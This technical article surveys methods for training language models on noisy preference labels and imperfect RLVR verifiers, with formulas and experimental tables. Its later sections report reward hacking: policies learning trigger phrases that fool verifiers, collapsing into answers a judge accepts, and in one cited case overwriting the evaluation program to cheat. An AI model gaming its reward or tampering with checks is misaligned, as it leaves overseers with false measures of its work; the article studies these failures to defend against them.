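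Filtering out pairs with a high loss carries the same risk, because a minority's consistent choices can also have a high loss. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) tracked the loss of each pair over several passes of reward-model training and treated pairs whose loss stayed high or fluctuated strongly as noise. In a test of helpfulness, a policy trained with a reward model fitted only to the remaining pairs won 40.7% of its comparisons and lost 21.6%. With the full dataset, the figures were 32.0% and 25.0%. GPT-4 was the only judge, so the test can't show whether the filtered policy served some people worse.

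### Correcting for a uniform flip rate

The two best-known corrections assume that an annotator's true choice flips with the same probability $\varepsilon$ on every pair, below one half. Write $L(w,l)$ for the DPO loss on the recorded choice and $L(l,w)$ for the loss on its reverse. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, uses label smoothing:

$$L_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,L(w,l) + \varepsilon\,L(l,w).$$

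Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the second term instead. Their robust DPO (rDPO) is the backward correction for class labels, applied to pairs:

$$L_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(w,l) - \varepsilon\,L(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Suppose people truly prefer one answer 90% of the time and 20% of the labels flip. The better answer then wins 74% of the recorded comparisons, and with enough data plain DPO learns a preference of 74%. cDPO learns only 64%, because label smoothing has the effect of flipping another 20% of the labels. The unbiased correction recovers the original 90%. All three methods rank the answers correctly, but cDPO learns the weakest preference between them.

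DPO, cDPO and rDPO differ in how strongly each pair pushes the policy toward the recorded choice. If the policy predicts that choice with probability $p$, the strength of the push is $1-p$ for DPO, $1-p-\varepsilon$ for cDPO and $1-p+\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ for rDPO. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, cDPO stops pushing when $p$ reaches 0.8 and pushes back above that, which limits how confidently the policy can fit a wrong label. With rDPO, the push never falls below 0.33, even on a label the policy has already fitted. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that rDPO also pushes harder than DPO on flipped pairs, but that correct pairs outnumber them. A policy that can memorize individual pairs may still fit the flipped labels.

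In theory, rDPO needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many comparisons as DPO on clean labels, the same factor as for two-class labels. It also needs the flip rate $\varepsilon$, which Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing by cross-validation. They tested rDPO on 10,000 pairs of film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward and flipping 40% of the labels uniformly at random, as rDPO assumes. After 1,000 training steps, the average reward was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for cDPO, compared with 0.99 for DPO on clean labels.

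### Experiments with random flips

Luo and colleagues tested a harder task, general instruction following. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, after flipping up to 30% of them at random. They gave rDPO and cDPO the true flip rate. A separate reward model then compared each policy's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a policy trained by DPO on clean labels, so 50% means equally good. The table shows the win rates, averaged over three runs:

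| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | not given | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | not given | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Plain DPO lost 15.5 points when 30% of the preference labels were flipped, and rDPO recovered about a third of that loss. rDPO's correction removes the bias from flipped labels but does not restore the information they destroy. By the square rule, the comparisons held only as much information as about 3,200 clean ones. cDPO did worse than plain DPO at every flip rate, as its double smoothing would suggest.

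RW-DPO, the reliability-weighted method of Luo and colleagues, gives comparison $i$ a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and models the probability of the recorded choice as $w_i p_i + (1-w_i)(1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is that probability under DPO's model. A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, ½ makes the pair uninformative, and 0 reverses the recorded preference. Training starts with DPO and all weights at 1, then alternates between updating the weights and the policy. A penalty keeps a weight at exactly 1 unless the policy clearly contradicts the label.

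RW-DPO's win rate did not fall as flips increased, but accurate detection of the flips can explain only part of this. The method lowered the weights of about 30% of the flipped pairs and 11% to 13% of the correct ones. At a 10% flip rate, roughly three quarters of the pairs it down-weighted had correct labels. PLC-DPO did equally well, although Luo and colleagues found that it corrected flipped pairs no more often than chance. Cho and colleagues report better targeting by a different measure. With 20% of labels flipped, a flipped pair received a higher "flipped" weight than an unflipped one about 73% of the time. Both methods also beat DPO when no flips were added, so some of their advantage may come from limiting the influence of pairs whose labels conflict with the policy, whether or not those labels are correct.

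The damage looks much smaller in an experiment by Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CompassDPO*. They trained Pythia-2.8B on about 26,900 comparisons of which answer is safer, and used GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. These win rates are not measured against clean DPO, so only the changes are comparable with those in the previous table:

| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
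|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2% | 45.1% | 43.2% | 41.8% |
| cDPO | 45.3% | 44.4% | 43.9% | 42.7% |
| rDPO | 46.5% | 46.3% | 44.1% | 43.0% |
| Dr. DPO | 57.4% | 56.6% | 54.8% | 52.9% |
| CompassDPO | 59.9% | 58.2% | 56.5% | 55.1% |

Flipping 30% of the preference labels lowered DPO's win rate by only 2.4 points, but that was about 60% of what DPO had gained over the untrained model's 40.2%. The flips also removed nearly three quarters of the safety gain. A safety classifier judged 73% of the untrained model's answers unsafe, compared with 57% after DPO on clean labels and 69% after DPO with 30% of labels flipped.

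Dr. DPO hedges against the worst plausible noise across the whole dataset, while CompassDPO limits the influence of individual pairs. Throughout training, CompassDPO shrinks the largest losses in each batch. After the first 30% of training, it also mixes in the reversed loss for a few pairs that the policy strongly contradicts. Shrinking large losses helped more when each part was tested alone. CompassDPO already led DPO by 15.7 points when Liu and colleagues added no flips, so added flips don't explain most of its lead.

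### When flips depend on the pair

Random flips suit a uniform correction. Suppose instead that annotators tire of comparing answers of very different lengths. They flip 60% of the labels on such pairs, which make up a third of the data, and none of the others. The overall flip rate is 20%, and people truly prefer the better answer 90% of the time in both groups:

| Pairs | Flip rate | Recorded wins for the better answer | Estimate after a uniform 20% correction |
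|---|---|---|---|
| Similar lengths | 0% | 90% | 117% |
| Very different lengths | 60% | 42% | 37% |

The correction makes both groups worse. On the pairs with the impossible estimate of 117%, the rDPO loss has no minimum, so training keeps increasing the margin. On the other pairs, most labels favour the worse answer, and the correction strengthens that majority. Flips that depend on the reward gap cause a related problem. If annotators make errors mostly on close pairs, assuming a uniform flip rate corrects those pairs too little and the clear ones too much.

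Luo and colleagues simulated both cases with a linear model of preferences and measured error as the angle between the learned and true directions. With random label flips, the average angle was 0.38 radians for both DPO and rDPO. It rose to 0.59 for both when the flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference. RW-DPO did only slightly better, at 0.57, while training on the correct labels gave 0.15.

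An instance-dependent loss gives each pair its own flip probability $\varepsilon_x$. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate it by logistic regression from the answers' lengths, how improbable the policy finds them, and the policy's reward margin. Their method, FA-DPO, minimizes

$$L_{\text{FA-DPO}} = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,p + \varepsilon_x\,(1-p)\big].$$

This is the forward correction with a separate noise rate for each pair. When $\varepsilon_x = 0$ it equals DPO, at ½ the pair has no effect, and above ½ training favours the reverse of the recorded choice. If the policy gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.1 and $\varepsilon_x$ is 0.2, the pair's gradient weight is 0.21, compared with 0.90 under DPO and 1.23 under rDPO. After a warm-up, training alternates between updating the flip model and updating the policy.

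Xu and colleagues tested FA-DPO on a one-billion-parameter model with flips that depended on features of each pair. The table shows how often the policy's implicit reward ranked clean test pairs correctly, where guessing would score 50%:

| Method | UltraFeedback, no added flips | UltraFeedback, 20% | UltraFeedback, 40% | HH_Golden, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% | 58.6% |
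| cDPO | 67.2% | 59.0% | 53.9% | 60.9% |
| rDPO | 70.1% | 61.7% | 47.7% | 56.8% |
| FA-DPO | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% | 98.8% |

With 40% of labels flipped, both uniform corrections performed close to chance on UltraFeedback. The quality of the policy's own answers changed less there. DPO's win rate against the starting model fell only from 67.0% to 64.4%, while FA-DPO's rose from 66.9% to 69.8%. On HH_Golden, where the two answers in a pair differ more, DPO's win rate fell from 87.0% to 26.9% and FA-DPO's from 88.7% to 78.6%.

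The test favours FA-DPO because a logistic formula generated the flips and FA-DPO fits a logistic formula. Xu and colleagues made the task harder by giving FA-DPO only the length features, but real annotators may err for reasons that none of the features capture. The theory is also partly circular, because the guarantee for the policy requires an accurate flip model, and the guarantee for the flip model requires a policy that already predicts the true preferences.

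The features also ignore the direction of the differences between answers. FA-DPO uses the absolute difference in length, so it can learn that annotators often err when lengths differ, but not that they favour the longer answer. An annotator with that habit errs mainly when the shorter answer is better, and a policy trained on those choices can raise its reward by padding its answers. Adding the direction to the flip model would create another problem, because some people want longer answers, and a developer can't distinguish that preference from a bias using the recorded choices alone. The developer could compare those choices with ones that careful annotators make between answers of equal length, or check whether the longer answers contain more of what the user asked for.

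## Rewards from a verifier that errs at random

Developers can often train a model on math problems or programming exercises without human preferences, because a program can check the answers. In each round of RLVR, the policy generates a group of answers to each prompt, the verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0, and a GRPO update changes the policy.

Gupta and Joshi name four places where errors enter this loop. The reference answer can be wrong. The software that extracts the final answer can pick out the wrong text or have unsuitable settings. The comparison can fail, for example when a checker marks two equal expressions as different. A policy that can edit files may also change the verifier. Verifier errors are easiest to analyze when they are random, meaning that their probability depends only on whether the answer is right.

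### How often verifiers err

Answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that on mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct. But the checkers reject 7% to 14% of correct answers on mathematics and 42% to 65% on general science questions. Acceptance rates also depend heavily on settings. Four configurations of common math checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten reference answers, all of which were mathematically correct.

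In an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were right. This widely quoted figure is easy to misread as the false negative rate, which is the share of right answers that are rejected. Suppose a model gives 800 right and 200 wrong answers, and a checker rejects all the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. The false negative rate is then 10%, but 80 of the 280 rejected answers, or 29%, are right.

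Unit tests tend to err in the other direction, because a program can pass every test and still fail on an input no test covers. When researchers wrote 80 times as many tests for HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, measured pass rates fell by as much as 28.9%. Stricter tests can also reject correct programs. Inspection found that only about half of the programs that passed the original tests of another set, MBPP, but failed an extended version were wrong.

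Model judges vary the most. The first two rows of this table come from Gupta and Joshi, and the other three from El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*:

| Verifier | Task | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | MATH-500 (competition problems) | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language model as verifier | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | GSM8K (school word problems) | 2.0% | 39.2% |
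| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | GSM8K | 21.6% | 32.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | APPS (programming) | 53% | 23.3% |

El Mansouri and colleagues created their wrong answers by changing numbers in correct solutions or adding bugs to working programs. A policy's own mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than these, so the false positive rates during training could differ.

### How random errors shrink the reward gap

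Let $f$ be the false positive rate and $m$ the false negative rate. A right answer earns a reward of 1 unless the verifier misses it, and a wrong answer earns 1 only by mistake, so the expected rewards are

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid \text{right}] = 1-m, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid \text{wrong}] = f.$$

With a perfect verifier the gap between them is 1. With random errors it is

$$J = 1 - f - m,$$

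which statisticians call Youden's index. At 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, a right answer earns 0.80 on average and a wrong one 0.10, so $J$ is 0.70. Among the verifiers in the table, $J$ ranges from 0.90 for the rule-based checker to 0.24 for RM-Mistral-7B.

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so only the gap $J$ between the average rewards for correct and incorrect answers affects training. Under Dr. GRPO, the variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the expected gradient is exactly $J$ times the gradient with perfect rewards. Random errors therefore weaken the average update without changing its direction. If the gradient estimate's variance stays about the same, restoring the signal-to-noise ratio takes roughly $1/J^2$ times as many answers, or about twice as many at $J = 0.70$. The same square rule applies to two-class labels, where flipping each label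 with probability $\eta$ gives $J = 1-2\eta$.

Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which noise changes. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation with perfect rewards and $\tilde\sigma$ the one with noisy rewards, the gradient shrinks by the factor $J\sigma/\tilde\sigma$. At $f = 0.10$ and $m = 0.20$, that factor depends on how often the model answers the question correctly:

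| Share of right answers | $\sigma$ | $\tilde\sigma$ | Remaining signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 95% | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.36 |

On a question the model gets right 5% of the time, a perfect verifier rewards only the right answers. With the noisy verifier, about 70% of the rewards go to wrong answers. The average update still favors right answers, because a right answer is eight times as likely as a wrong one to earn a reward.

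### Learning, drift and decline

Random errors might only slow training down, or they might also change where it ends. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, study this with a simplified model of a single question. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy answers it wrongly. The average advantage of a right answer exceeds that of a wrong one by $J/\tilde\sigma$. An update lowers the log-odds of a wrong answer in proportion to $p(1-p)$ times this difference, and a change in the log-odds changes $p$ itself by a further factor of $p(1-p)$. With learning rate $\lambda$, this gives

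$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\lambda\,\frac{J}{\tilde\sigma}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2 .$$

Every factor except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines what happens:

- If $J > 0$, wrong answers become steadily rarer and $p$ approaches 0.
- If $J = 0$, right and wrong answers earn the same average reward, and the policy only drifts at random.
- If $J < 0$, wrong answers earn more on average, and $p$ approaches 1.

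As long as $J$ is positive, training leads to the same policy as it would with perfect rewards, but takes longer. Rad and colleagues estimate that it needs about twice as many updates at $J = 0.5$. The result assumes small updates, unlimited training and no penalty for moving away from the reference model.

They tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. A set of unit tests served as the true verdict, and they flipped its results at random. Each run lasted 1,410 updates with eight answers per prompt and no penalty. The table gives average accuracy on 594 held-out problems over five runs, for a model that started at 12.8%:

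| $J$ | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy after training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The change in direction at $J = 0$ is clear. The claim that noise doesn't affect the endpoint remains untested, because accuracy was still rising when the runs stopped. The collapse at $J = -0.1$ is surprisingly large for such a small negative value. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing policy may have written longer answers, which earned no reward when they exceeded the length limit. Right answers that were cut off would then count as more false negatives and lower $J$ further.

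At $J = 0.3$, false positives do more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this with the final stage of learning, but their formulas imply that false negatives do more harm at that stage. The share of wrong answers eventually falls as $1/t^2$ when there are no false negatives, but only as $1/t$ when there are some.

Their equation fits the result better at the start of training. With 12.8% right answers, $\tilde\sigma$ is 0.19 if all errors are false negatives and 0.44 if all are false positives, so the policy should improve about 2.3 times as fast in the first case. With only false negatives, every reward goes to a right answer, whereas with a false positive rate of 70%, more than 80% of the rewards go to wrong ones. The equation predicts that false negatives slow improvement more once the model is right more than half the time. False positives may therefore be the more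 harmful random error only on questions that the model usually fails.

### Why experiments disagree about the damage

Some models tolerate a lot of random noise. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for all answers to a random 40% of the questions, which lowered $J$ to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when the rewards for 30% of the questions were reversed, even though $J$ was higher, at 0.4.

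El Mansouri and colleagues found losses between 0.2 and 30.7 points. They flipped individual rewards at random while training small models with Dr. GRPO:

| Model and benchmark | No noise | $J = 0.7$ | $J = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3% | 69.4% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7% | 59.8% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9% | 39.7% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8% | 51.0% | 52.6% |
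| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2% | 39.5% | 24.9% |

How many points a model loses to noise clearly depends on the model, but neither size nor family predicts it. At $J = 0.3$, Qwen3-4B lost 27 points and Llama-3.2-3B lost almost none. Llama-3.2-3B may look robust because it learns little even from perfect rewards, and so has little to lose from noise. The equation of Rad and colleagues predicts slow improvement for any positive $J$, so it can't explain why Llama-3.1-8B collapsed. However, the equation describes the average update, and real updates from small groups vary around that average.

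The effect also depends on whether rewards are flipped individually or by group. In another experiment in the survey, reversing all the rewards in up to 15% of groups lowered scores by less than 2 points, while flipping only 10% of individual rewards lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7. This is probably because reversing a whole group leaves its standard deviation unchanged. If every answer in a group is wrong, reversal gives all of them a reward of 1, and GRPO learns nothing from the group. Individual flips instead reward a few of the wrong answers at random.

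Some of the losses that El Mansouri and colleagues found could come from training without clipping, GRPO's usual limit on how far an update can change a token's probability. Gupta and Joshi note that restoring clipping in a short test raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points. El Mansouri and colleagues point out that clipping makes updates more stable but doesn't remove the bias in the rewards.

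A penalty for moving away from the reference model can lower the endpoint itself. With a penalty of fixed strength $\beta$, training settles where the pull of the rewards balances the pull of the reference model. If the reference model's success rate is $s_0$, the final rate $s$ satisfies

$$\log\frac{s}{1-s} = \log\frac{s_0}{1-s_0} + \frac{J}{\beta\,\tilde\sigma}.$$

El Mansouri and colleagues prove that noise always lowers $s$. The size of the drop depends on $\beta$. For an initial success rate of 20%, $f = 0.10$ and $m = 0.20$, the formula gives a final rate of about 50% at $\beta = 1$, compared with 68% for perfect rewards. At $\beta = 0.1$ both rates exceed 99.9%, so in this idealized model noise can't explain a large loss when the penalty is weak.

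A run at $J = 0.3$ needs more than three times as many updates as a run with perfect rewards, but these experiments gave both the same number. Much of the measured damage may therefore come from stopping the noisy runs too early. Longer runs would test this.

Results for Qwen models on MATH-500 need extra care. Random rewards have $J = 0$ and should produce no learning, yet Gupta and Joshi report that they raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Clipping may have strengthened reasoning patterns that the model already had. The model had probably also seen the test problems, since it could complete 54.6% of them from the first 60% of their text. Llama and OLMo2 models trained on random rewards gained little or got worse. In the experiment by Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B failed to learn when the rewards were reversed for half of the questions,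 so its improvement when 40% were reversed probably came from the rewards.

### Correcting the policy gradient

Correcting rewards is an older idea than RLVR. Tom Everitt and colleagues showed in 2017 that corrupt rewards in just a few states can make an agent do almost as badly as possible. In 2020, Jingkang Wang, Yang Liu and Bo Li described random reward errors with a transition matrix and derived an unbiased replacement for the noisy reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the backward and forward corrections for noisy labels to RLVR.

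Backward correction replaces the observed reward $\tilde r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - f}{J}.$$

At $f = 0.10$ and $m = 0.20$, a reward of 1 becomes 1.29 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.14. The average reward is then $0.8 \times 1.29 - 0.2 \times 0.14 = 1$ for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, as with a perfect verifier.

Standard GRPO cancels this correction. It only shifts and rescales the rewards, and GRPO undoes both by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so the advantages are unchanged. Cai and colleagues therefore skip the division by the standard deviation. El Mansouri and colleagues either do the same or divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that error-free rewards would have had.

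Without that division, and with the same error rates for every question, backward correction multiplies every advantage by $1/J$. Adam, the usual optimizer, largely cancels a constant rescaling of the whole gradient, so the main remaining effect is a weaker penalty relative to the reward. A developer might get the same benefit by lowering $\beta$. In all 16 random-flip comparisons that El Mansouri and colleagues made with Dr. GRPO, the correction raised accuracy, by 0.5 to 15.5 points. At $J = 0.7$, it brought Llama-3.2-1B to 71.0%, above the 65.7% the model reached with perfect rewards. They suggest that the correction acts as a regularizer. Rescaling adds no information about which answers are right, so another possibility is that the original settings were poor for this model.

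Forward correction needs only the false negative rate, $m$. In place of an advantage, it gives each accepted answer the weight $m$ and each rejected one $m-1$, or 0.2 and −0.8 when $m = 0.20$. A right answer then gets an average weight of $0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0$, and a wrong one gets $0.1 \times 0.2 - 0.9 \times 0.8 = -0.70$, or $-J$. On average, training therefore raises the share of right answers by making wrong ones less likely.

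These weights are the noisy reward minus a constant, $1-m$. Unlike GRPO, which subtracts the group average, the method still pushes the policy away from a group's answers when all of them fail. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that subtracting any constant leaves the expected gradient unchanged, at least before clipping and penalties. This helps explain why accuracy barely changed when they gave the method a wrong value of $m$. Backward correction did worse when they overestimated the error rates, because dividing by a smaller $J$ enlarges the rewards and their variance.

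Cai and colleagues estimate $m$ during training by sending a random 10% of the rejected answers to TinyV, a small language model that acts as a second verifier. Suppose the rule-based checker accepts 400 of 1,024 answers and rejects 624. TinyV checks about 62 of the rejected answers and overturns 10, which suggests about 100 false negatives in total. The estimated rate is $100/(100+400) = 20\%$, which the method averages with earlier estimates to reduce random variation. The calculation assumes that every accepted answer is right and that TinyV's verdicts are correct, so if TinyV accepts wrong answers, the estimate is too high.

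### Gains with real verifiers

Cai and colleagues compared four sources of reward, using the checkers' natural errors instead of artificial flips. In the "second check" column, answers that TinyV overturned earned a reward but there was no further correction. The figures are average accuracy on six sets of math problems:

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Language model as judge | Rule plus second check | Second check and forward correction |
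|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

Forward correction beat the plain rule-based checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points. The second check alone did worse than the plain checker for three of the four models, so the gain doesn't come simply from restoring lost rewards. When each model had eight attempts at a problem, forward correction helped two models and slightly hurt the other two. Training on the judge's rewards gave worse results than training on rule-based rewards for every model, and left Llama-3.2-3B scoring lower than before training.

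El Mansouri and colleagues applied backward correction to the reward models in the table of error rates. They estimated the rates on 20% of the training problems and needed reference answers for those problems. With Dr. GRPO, the correction added 2.3 to 6.7 points on GSM8K, and 0.1 and 1.5 points on programming problems.

One of their comparisons gives a rough idea of how much such results vary by chance. They also ran standard GRPO with the form of backward correction that the division cancels, so it should have been as accurate as uncorrected training. With one reward model, accuracy was 72.8% with the correction and 76.5% without it. Unless the implementations differed in some detail, two equivalent methods ended nearly 4 points apart, more than most of the gains with real verifiers.

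## Verifier errors that depend on the question or the answer

Corrections for random errors assume that every wrong answer has the same chance of earning a reward, which is rarely true of real verifiers. A test suite with no negative inputs accepts every program that fails only on negative numbers, and a mistake in an answer key makes the verifier reject every right answer to that question. Training makes rewarded answers more likely, so if one kind of wrong answer reliably earns a reward, the policy can learn to produce it. The verifier's error rate then rises during training, whereas the rate of random errors stays the same.

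### How wrong answers can take over

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, describe this process with two quantities. Let $p$ be the share of the policy's answers that the verifier accepts, and $q$ the share of those accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a right answer, accuracy is $p(1-q)$. Training raises $p$, because $p$ is the average reward, but nothing in the reward holds $q$ down. If $p$ rises from 40% to 90% while $q$ rises from 25% to 80%, the reward more than doubles and accuracy falls from 30% to 18%. In general, accuracy falls whenever

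$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}.$$

The left side is the accuracy lost as wrong answers make up more of the accepted ones, and the right side is the accuracy gained from accepting more answers.

Whether $q$ grows depends on how an update to one answer affects the others. The simplest policy has one question, a separate adjustable score for each answer, and three possible answers: a right one, a wrong one that the verifier accepts, and one that it rejects. For this policy, the formula of Moya and colleagues reduces to

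$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{q}{1-q} = p(1-p)(2q-1),$$

so wrong answers gain ground only if they already make up more than half of the accepted ones. In a real network, answers share parameters, and an update that favors right answers over rejected ones may favor the accepted wrong ones even more. In a simulation with shared parameters, accuracy rose when $q$ started at 10%, rose and then fell when it started at 30%, and fell throughout when it started at 50%.

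Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to rules. The verifier checked only the end of the result, and each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except at the end. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were right. This case is extreme because the model's earlier fine-tuning had included examples of the accepted wrong answers.

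### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic errors on sums of three to six decimal numbers, a task with a perfect checker. They added one kind of error at a time to that checker and trained two models for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each step used 64 new questions with four answers each. The table gives the results on 500 further questions. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is right, and pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is right.

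| Error in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B, pass@1 | Qwen3-1.7B, pass@16 | OLMo3-7B, pass@1 | OLMo3-7B, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 86.2% | 16.2% | 75.8% |
| None | 85.6% | 91.0% | 93.5% | 96.2% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 89.2% | 87.4% | 92.8% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 89.4% | 80.0% | 87.0% |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 88.8% | 93.0% | 95.2% |
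| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 87.4% | 54.3% | 70.4% |
| Accepts any answer with a certain polite opening | 64.3% | 90.0% | 54.3% | 82.6% |
| Accepts any answer with a certain word linked to programming | 0.6% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 21.2% |

Egashira and colleagues conclude that random errors and systematic false negatives only delay learning. The Qwen results support this, but OLMo finished 13.5 points lower when the verifier rejected half of the right answers at random. A model can learn to avoid a systematic false negative. In one test, the verifier rejected every right answer written in English, and at first nearly all of them were. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo learned to fool the program that detected the language, and both then improved at arithmetic. A model can't avoid the error this way if the verifier rejects every answer to a category of questions,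 because it gets no useful signal on those questions.

Systematic false positives led to a plateau or a collapse. When the verifier accepted near misses, the share of wrong answers it accepted approached 100% by about step 50. Nearly every answer in a group then earned the same reward, so learning stopped. Accuracy stayed above its starting point because getting close to the true value still requires most of the arithmetic.

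The two keywords show why the type of error matters more than its frequency. Both guaranteed a reward, but after the polite opening the model went on to solve the problem much as before, while after the programming word it wrote code it had no way to run and made up the output.

To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage. It is the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would receive from a perfect verifier:

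$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i),$$

where $S_t$ is the set of answers that contain trigger $t$. Suppose one of four answers is right, so its advantage is +1.73 and that of the others is −0.58. If the trigger appears in the right answer and one wrong answer, its conditional advantage is +0.58. They then trained about 60 copies of OLMo, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of them illustrate the pattern:

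| Answers that contain the phrase before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases that tended to accompany right answers spread along with those answers and caused a plateau. Phrases that tended to accompany wrong answers caused a collapse if they were common at the start. If they were rare, they usually disappeared before the policy could exploit them.

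The same faulty verifier can therefore ruin training for one model without affecting another. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never used the programming word during training, so it learned as if the verifier were perfect. The harm also depends on how reliably the word is rewarded. When the verifier rewarded it only 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't collapse completely, and at 50% it was close to normal. A likely reason is that a word rewarded half the time offers no advantage once the policy can solve more than half of the questions without it.

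A lower initial error rate can lead to a worse result. Egashira and colleagues changed the near-miss rule to accept wrong answers on only one side of the true value. This roughly halved the range of wrong answers that earned a reward, but final accuracy was lower, especially for OLMo. They suggest the one-sided rule pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

### Exploitable errors in practical verifiers

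Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Their survey describes several cases where nobody planted the trigger. In one study with a language model as judge, 94% of the policy's outputs became a stock phrase that the judge accepted. In another, five of ten training runs on math problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. When a policy could overwrite the program that evaluated its code, it cheated in 99.9% of its attempts, and its real success rate fell to 1.2%.

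Other false positives appear harmless. In one experiment from the survey, incomplete unit tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.2 points. The share of false positives didn't grow over 800 steps. A program that passes incomplete tests usually does so for a reason specific to that problem, so the policy may have had no single pattern to learn.

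Developers can also search for triggers that fool a judge and retrain the judge on them. In a test that Gupta and Joshi describe, this cut the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42 and prevented every collapse that false positives had caused. However, a new search found other triggers that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

### What an occasional trusted check achieves

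Moya and colleagues prove that no monitoring program can detect accepted errors, the wrong answers that the verifier accepts, from the training record alone. The record contains the prompts, the answers, the rewards and everything computed from them. When the verifier accepts an answer, the reward is 1 whether the answer is right or wrong, so the record is the same in both cases. For the same reason, no automatic adjustment based on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking the loss of right answers.

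The proof allows for every possible division of accepted answers into right and wrong ones. A person who reads the outputs can rule out most of these divisions. For example, an empty answer to a math problem is clearly wrong. That judgment is additional information about correctness, which is necessary according to the theorem.

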